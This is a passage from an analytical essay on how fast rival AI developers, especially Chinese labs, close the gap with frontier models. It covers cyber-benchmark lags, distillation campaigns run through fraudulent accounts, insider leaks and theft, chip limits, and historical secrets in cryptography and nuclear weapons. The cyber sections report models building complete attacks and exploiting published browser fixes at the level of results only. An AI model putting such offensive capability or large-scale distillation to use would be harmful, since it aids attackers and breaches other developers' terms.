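| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | Not given | 6–7 months |

The first four rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest were for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at every level of difficulty.

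The simulated network, The Last Ones, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. V4 got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for cyber when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of long-term planning.

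Lyptus Research, a safety research group, estimated a similar lag. It tested models on 291 tasks and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind the best models. The length of task that the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could complete tasks about half as long.

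AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but its four-month figure is favourable to GLM-5.2 because it measures the lag behind models that GLM-5.2 had already matched. Those models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February, shortly before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that matching the earlier models did not predict whether open models would soon match the later ones. In October, Barry and a colleague reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. This would fit a lag that grew once open models had stronger models to match, but the figure comes from a different set of tests, so it can't establish that the lag grew.

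### Has anyone matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is the most useful recent case for thinking about a state project because Anthropic withheld both the model and the details of how it made the advance. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. CAISI's July scores compare Mythos Preview with three later models.

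| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 66% | 71% | 48% | 39% |
| PortBench | 80% | 78% | 61% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 90% | 81% | 87% | 75% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It was level with Mythos Preview, within the margin of error, on hacking challenges and PortBench, but clearly behind on ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it can turn that flaw into a working attack. Two weeks is far too short to have copied anything from the announcement, so OpenAI must have been developing the abilities on which GPT-5.5 was level in parallel with Anthropic.

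Chinese developers were further away. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached the hardest level, which requires running any code the attacker wants on the target machine, on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, it got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K3 was only about four and a half months behind at release, so a general score can badly understate the gap in a particular skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness.

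GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, came closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored.

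This time, outside evidence partly supported the developer. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and criticised Z.ai's safeguards in the post, so it had some reason to stress GLM-5.3's dangers. But Epoch AI also found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

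Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 improved greatly but did not clearly match the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. Counting back Barry's lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

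If building complete attacks counts as a match, Z.ai took a little over four months from Anthropic's announcement, or between five and six months from the start of Anthropic's internal use in February. If a match requires equal performance across cyber tasks, the evidence through October does not show that Z.ai had achieved it. Matching Mythos Preview in general ability is harder still, and scaling01 did not expect Chinese developers to do it until March 2027.

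Z.ai may not have needed Anthropic's secret to make this progress on cyber. Mythos Preview improved on many kinds of task at once, but a rival can catch up on one of them by concentrating on it, and Z.ai trained for skills closely related to cyber.

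## How rivals caught up: publication, model outputs, staff, theft and chips

Rivals have caught up in several ways, and secrecy would block only some of them. If Chinese developers stay within about six months of American ones by training on American models' outputs, a state project that released nothing would leave them further behind, but secrecy would change little if they find the same methods themselves.

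Distillation is by far the best documented channel, because the copying passes through the victim's servers and leaves logs. A researcher who changes employers and remembers what worked leaves no such record, so the amount of evidence for each channel is a poor guide to how much it matters.

### Knowing that a result is possible

A breakthrough shows rivals that a result is possible, which encourages them to try for it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that other athletes soon broke once the first had. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Publicity seems to have helped rivals of GPT-3 and o1 in the same way.

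None of these cases isolates the effect, because rivals also learned something about the method. The Q* rumours come closest, and they seem to have helped rivals little before OpenAI publicly demonstrated o1.

A state project could withhold the demonstration, but its existence would be harder to hide, because rivals could notice a very large data centre or a group of well-known researchers who had stopped publishing. The project would also reveal the result once it used the model visibly, for example in a cyber operation that no known system could have carried out.

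### Papers and open weights

Once DeepSeek had published R1's training method, any developer with a good base model could try it. Open weights help rivals even more, because they save the cost of pre-training. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays one explanation of how Chinese developers keep up: DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier, and the others close the remaining gap through post-training. This account is second-hand, and it can't fully explain how companies such as Alibaba, which train their own base models, keep up.

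American developers learn from Chinese releases too. Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began the next stage of training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that rivals identify, reverse-engineer and replicate each advance, and that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no similar speed-up in China's catching up with the US, so the halving may depend on which models and benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose.

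A state project can stop its own staff from publishing a discovery, but it can't stop anyone else from publishing the same one. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which developers use to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. DeepMind's paper ended whatever advantage the two companies had, and better security at either one could not have prevented that loss.

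Epoch AI points out that large developers follow the academic literature and can copy open models. A closed project could therefore still use everything its rivals published while publishing nothing itself.

### What developers have reported about distillation

Through distillation, a developer can give its own model some of a stronger model's abilities without ever learning the algorithm behind them. It sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

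The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
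| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced the kind of training data that OpenAI had tried to protect by hiding o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is public. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

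Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It published its conclusions but not the logs. It also has a policy interest in those conclusions, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

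Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says that Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models. Just Security quotes OpenAI telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models".

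### The US accusation against six companies

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

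Some of the details about DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three was available. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, and both it and GPT-5, released that August, are too late for the mid-2025 cutoff. DeepSeek could still have distilled from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the original R1, since both were available in time, but the accusation doesn't establish how much that contributed to DeepSeek's quick response to o1.

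The agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and the release dates are consistent with this claim. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days later. That would be enough time to use Fable's outputs in the last stages of training, but hardly enough to build the base model on them. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

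DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms, and added that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too. That last point is a defence of distillation itself, so it would apply even if the companies had done everything the agencies alleged.

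### How much distillation explains

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, tries to estimate how much useful data the campaigns produced. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he gets 150–400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where such data would go, so he thinks the campaigns' data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

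Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At his own rate of tokens per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, so DeepSeek's total may not be trivial. But some of the exchanges were for grading and rewording, and a developer that already has a strong model gains less from the same data.

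The best direct evidence of how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek's experiments distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes from this and a few other cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold for a broad set of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one such as mathematics. Distillation probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

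Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and Lambert points out that another model's answers can't substitute for them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues, from a model developer's point of view, that data from frontier models gives a new reasoning model a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

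Other analysts credit efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese developers had cut the complexity of attention by an order of magnitude. Attention is the calculation a model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. Burke thinks a chip shortage pushed them to do it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, researchers who disputed the claims about Kimi K3 likewise cited its technical innovations, along with the lack of evidence for distillation.

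Efficiency and distillation can both be part of the explanation, since a more efficient attention mechanism saves compute whatever data the model learns from. The reports by Anthropic and the US agencies make large-scale distillation likely, but they don't show that it was the core of Chinese development. The need for separate reinforcement learning is a good reason to doubt that it was.

Rivals could not distill a model that a state project kept to itself. They could still distill other companies' models, including open ones. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks open models are now strong enough to reduce the need to distill Claude and GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies. But distilling these other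 models could not give rivals an ability that only the state project's model had.

### Staff, gossip and the 2.5-month estimate

A rival usually needs a document or a person with inside knowledge to learn how the leader built its model. Researchers move from the largest developers to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but Epoch AI notes that they also move the other way. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore probably spreads more knowledge among American companies than from America to China. That could explain why American rivals catch up sooner than Chinese ones, but so could their greater supply of chips.

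Employees can also pass on information without changing jobs. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem like leaks of important secrets, and that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. It is much harder to find a documented case of a particular method spreading this way and shortening a rival's lag.

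In May 2026, Shlegeris estimated how useful this inside information was. He compared a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the usual access to its private information, to a crystal ball that revealed everything he would know n months later. He judged that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5, which was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

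This was a personal judgement, and Buck and Anders say they are not very sure of it. They considered three kinds of knowledge: safety work, model capabilities, and algorithms and architecture. They thought insiders gained most from knowing about safety work and least from knowing about algorithms.

The estimate does not measure how long a rival would need to copy a secret. A rival would care much more about algorithms than Shlegeris did, and would still have to make a method work after learning about it. Shlegeris is also unusually well connected, so he had less to gain from becoming an employee than most outsiders would. But an employee learns about only one company, and not everything about it.

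Buck and Anders also doubt that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. But they say in a footnote that developers probably trained the open-weight models with substantial distillation. This weakens their argument, because the gap in capability would then understate how far behind those developers' algorithms are.

A rough calculation suggests how large this effect could be. If distillation saves a factor f in compute, and ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor g each year, then distillation is worth

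12 × ln(f) / ln(g) months.

If f = 3, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", distillation would save 7.4 months at Epoch AI's rate of progress (g = 6) and 3 to 5 months at MIRI's rates (g = 16 to 60). A developer six months behind on scores would be 9 to 13 months behind without distillation. The factor of three is little better than a guess, and Lambert doubts that the benefit of distillation would be easy to measure in time.

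### Why a compact idea is hard to guard

RAND's study of algorithmic insights examined more systematically how secrets could escape. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in security and AI research, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They identified 44 routes in nine categories, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, planted job candidates, wiretaps and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

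They rated human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Even an amateur can exploit a careless former employee or trick someone into giving up a password, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The workshop participants also stressed that staff could reveal information without meaning to, in casual conversation or a conference talk. These ratings are opinions about what attackers could do and don't measure how often secrets are lost.

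Model weights are easier to protect than algorithmic insights because they are large and can stay in one place. R1's 671 billion parameters would fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so a company can keep the file on a few servers and watch for large transfers. An insight may be in the code, meeting notes and the memory of everyone who has used it. The main formula in R1's training fits on one line, and the clipping limit that DeepSeek called crucial is a single number. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

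Some insights are too large to pass on in conversation. A complete training pipeline, for example, may take tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a project can't assume that its most important discoveries will be the large ones.

At RAND's highest security level, staff would work on secret insights only in isolated, shielded buildings. They could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

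A state project could impose these rules more easily than a company could, but they would slow its research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The buildings and security clearances could take years to arrange, longer than most of the measured lags, so a government that started only after a breakthrough would probably be too late to protect it.

### A theft case in court

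The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how simple theft can be. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he had copied thousands of pages of confidential material while becoming involved with technology companies in China. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023.

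Most of the material concerned Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, so the case is only indirect evidence about training methods. The verdict shows that an insider could remove secrets from one of the world's largest technology companies for months without being caught, but not that the stolen material helped any Chinese developer catch up. Tighter controls on devices and copying would have made this method much harder, but would do little to stop an employee from passing on what they remember.

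### Having the method but not the chips

A rival can know exactly what to do and still lag because it lacks compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Much of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so having less slows the search for new methods as well as the final training run. Even a developer that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

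Distillation can partly make up for this shortage. Lambert argues that a company that has money but too few chips can buy another developer's outputs instead of generating its own data, and that getting round a ban on an online service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. But Anthropic points out that distilling capabilities at scale also requires advanced chips.

Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

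Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This would lengthen its average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows between releases. On average, the lag is half an interval longer than on release day, so going from a release every six months to one every twelve would add three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, which is about the recent six-month lag plus these three months.

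The effect on China as a whole could be smaller, because other developers would release models between Moonshot's releases. The rule is also only a few weeks old, and Moonshot's reported forecast assumes the company will lose all access, which may not happen.

A lag caused by a shortage of chips would exist even if the leader published its method, so a state project shouldn't credit it to secrecy. A shortage could make a leak to a Chinese developer less damaging, but it wouldn't slow American companies that have plenty of compute. The shortage might also push Chinese developers towards more efficient algorithms that a well-supplied state project had not looked for.

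| Channel or cause | Strength of the evidence | Would secrecy close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a result is possible | Moderate; rivals usually learned something about the method too | Mostly, until the project visibly uses its model |
| Papers and open weights | Strong | Only for the project's own work |
| Distillation | Strong that it happened, weak on how much it shortened the lag | Yes, for the project's own model |
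| Staff movement and gossip | Weak; mostly anecdotes and expert judgement | Partly, at a high cost to research |
| Theft | Strong that it happens, weak that it helped a rival catch up | Partly; insiders remain a risk |
| Shortage of chips, which lengthens the lag | Strong that it matters, weak on the number of months | No; this depends on chip supply and export controls |

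## How long secret algorithms and weapon designs lasted inside states

Outsiders rarely know when an AI company discovered a method or when a rival found the same one. Both dates are now public for a few older government secrets. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had the main ideas of public-key cryptography about two to six and a half years before academics published them. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret a technique for attacking ciphers for about 16 years. These secrets lasted much longer than AI developers usually take to match each other's scores. However, few outsiders worked on cryptography at the time, and GCHQ made almost no use of its lead.

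### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and supplying keys to a large military network was slow and expensive. The British military expected this to get worse as radios became cheap enough for every soldier to carry one. In 1969 it asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look into the problem, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999).

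Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone assumed secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper could not subtract the noise without knowing what it was.

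Ellis proved that encrypted messages could work in a similar way, using three enormous look-up tables that anyone is allowed to see:

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z.
3. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table and finds p.

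An eavesdropper sees x and z but can't recover k if the tables are large and random enough. In modern terms, x is the public key and k is the private key. Nobody could build tables of that size, so Ellis's report of January 1970 showed only that such a system was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks (2008) recounts in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection to the idea in principle but could not think of a way to implement it. Several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

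Cocks himself joined GCHQ in September 1973 and found a practical method about six weeks later. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. The recipient therefore keeps two primes, P and Q, secret and publishes N = P × Q. The sender encrypts a message M as

C = M^N mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35, and the message 3 becomes 3³⁵ mod 35 = 12. To decrypt it, the recipient finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Here P′ is 5, because 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. Then 12⁵ mod 7 = 3, which is the original message. An eavesdropper who knew only N would first have to find its factors, which is easy for 35 but not for a number hundreds of digits long.

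Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson described another scheme in January 1974 and later thought of a simpler one. In the simpler scheme, two people openly agree on a base x and a modulus q, then one picks a secret number a and the other a secret number b. They exchange x^a mod q and x^b mod q, and each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number. Both end up with x^(ab) mod q, which they can use as a key.

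### Rediscovery in the open

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 without a working example. That November they published a method almost identical to Williamson's simpler one. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the RSA algorithm, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

| Secret | Known inside | Published outside | Lag | Disclosed by the holder |
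|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | From December 1997 |
| RSA | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | From December 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 years | From December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | May 1994 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The June date comes from the conference listed in Ellis's references, but his main text dates the paper to April, and Cocks dates it to January. Williamson did not write up his simpler scheme until 10 August 1976, so the lag between the two written accounts was only about three months. Singh says Williamson discovered it in early 1974, which would make the lag nearly three years, but Singh seems to have merged Williamson's two schemes. Ellis and Cocks, who were both there, describe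 them as separate.

GCHQ is unlikely to have exaggerated its lead, although the dates for its work come from its own papers, which it released more than 20 years later. It has since published scans of early originals that closely match the retyped versions, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

There is no sign that a leak helped the academics. The NSA knew about the British work by the early 1980s, and Diffie apparently heard a rumour through the agency, but he visited Ellis only in September 1982, long after publishing. GCHQ considered disclosing the work in 1984 but backed away when a retired intelligence officer's memoirs caused a scandal. The secrets had stopped being useful to a state project in 1976 and 1977, when the academics published the methods, so GCHQ's continued silence until 1997 protected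 only the fact that it had found them first.

Outsiders also went beyond GCHQ almost immediately. Diffie and Hellman's first paper solved the problem of authentication, or checking who sent a message, which had worried GCHQ. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the British had not thought of digital signatures at all. GCHQ also had not anticipated the system that Ralph Merkle and Hellman based on the "knapsack" problem in 1977, though it turned out to be weak.

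### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ shared the discovery with allied agencies and studied how to use it, but did not put it into service. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency concluded, correctly at the time, that the method was too expensive. It would have needed special-purpose hardware and still been very slow, and the whole aim had been to save money on distributing keys.

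According to Cocks's history, the first commercial products appeared in about 1985. GCHQ would have had to keep the method secret for around 12 years after Cocks discovered it to still be its only user when the hardware was ready, but the secret lasted less than a third of that time.

Secrecy also had a commercial cost, because GCHQ's managers had ruled out a patent, partly to avoid revealing the work. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public to block the patent, but his superiors overruled him. Ellis told Diffie in 1982, "You people did much more with it than we did."

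An AI project could probably use a better training method much sooner, by applying it to its next model. But the GCHQ case shows that a project may not gain an advantage for the whole time it alone knows a method.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. It scrambles a 64-bit block of text in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the designers had left themselves a secret way in.

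Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave a different explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the IBM team already knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided not to publish its design reasons, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, weakening America's advantage in cryptography.

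In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, and studies how the difference changes from round to round. DES mixes in the key using the "exclusive or" operation (⊕), which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When both messages have the same key bits mixed in, the key cancels out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

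The attacker therefore knows the difference going into the next step without knowing the key. That step uses S-boxes, small tables that turn six bits into four. In one of them, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. If all 16 output differences were equally common, each would occur for only 2 of the 32 pairs. The attacker can chain such likely differences through the rounds to predict how the two encrypted messages should differ. A pair that fits the prediction reveals information about the key.

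IBM's main defence was to limit how predictable each S-box could be. No output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that the difference passes through multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by at most about 1/4. After 20 S-boxes, the chance is at most

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion.

This calculation treats the S-boxes as independent, which is only approximately true. Against the full cipher, the best version of the attack that Coppersmith discusses requires the target's machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith considers this infeasible.

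Outside researchers reached the technique gradually. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the technique in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir then showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (19 July 1990) that the technique could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The technique had been secret for about 14 years when outsiders first used part of it, and 16 when they published all of it.

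Coppersmith had an interest in defending a cipher he helped design. But his account fits the S-boxes, which had been public since the 1970s. Other researchers had already worked out several of his design rules from them, and IBM is unlikely to have met those rules by accident.

DES is closer to a modern AI product than GCHQ's unused discovery, because anyone could study the finished cipher while the knowledge behind it stayed secret. OpenAI also hid o1's training method, but the model visibly did something new, and rivals had comparable models within months. DES only resisted an attack that outsiders didn't know about, which gave them far fewer clues. The S-boxes may also have helped hide the technique, since researchers who attacked DES were working on a cipher built to withstand it. FEAL was an easier target, and it motivated the first version of Biham and Shamir's attack, described in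 *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

IBM benefited immediately from knowing the technique, because it could design a stronger cipher. How much the NSA gained by using the technique against other countries' ciphers is not public.

### The Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a secret with enormous military value. The dates of the Soviet delays are well established, but the delays include both the time needed to get an idea and the time needed to build the weapon.

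| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Discovery of the two-stage hydrogen bomb design | 1951 | March or April 1954 | About 3 years |
| First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 3 years |
| First test of a two-stage bomb with solid fusion fuel | 1 March 1954 | 22 November 1955 | Nearly 21 months |

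The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bomb tests is weak evidence of how long the design would have taken to rediscover, because the Soviet Union stole it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American project, passed on information about the bomb, and *RDS-37*, a short history of the Soviet weapons, describes the first Soviet bomb as a copy of the American plutonium design. Even with the design, Soviet engineers had to obtain uranium, make plutonium in reactors and build the weapon. This work probably took up much of the four years, though the test dates alone do not show how much.

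The idea behind the hydrogen bomb was itself harder to get. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses and ignites a separate stage containing fusion fuel. American scientists had thought of compression by radiation in 1946, but only as a way to ignite a different design, a long tube of liquid deuterium. In 1951, Edward Teller, building on a proposal by Stanislaw Ulam, realised that compression by radiation could be the basis of the whole bomb.

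Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the 1946 idea in March 1948. Soviet leaders had it translated and assessed within weeks, but their scientists did not grasp the importance of radiation compression until 1954. Soviet secrecy was partly to blame, since Yakov Zel'dovich was the only member of his theoretical group who could read the file. But American scientists, who were not relying on a restricted foreign document, also needed five years to see how the idea could be used.

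Some of the stolen information was a distraction. Fuchs's material described the tube, and by 1953 Soviet scientists had concluded that it was a dead end, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb*. But his 1948 report led the government to set up a second theoretical group, which included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov then proposed a "layer cake" of uranium and fusion fuel, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) adds that the Soviets learned from Fuchs's information that thermonuclear weapons were theoretically possible.

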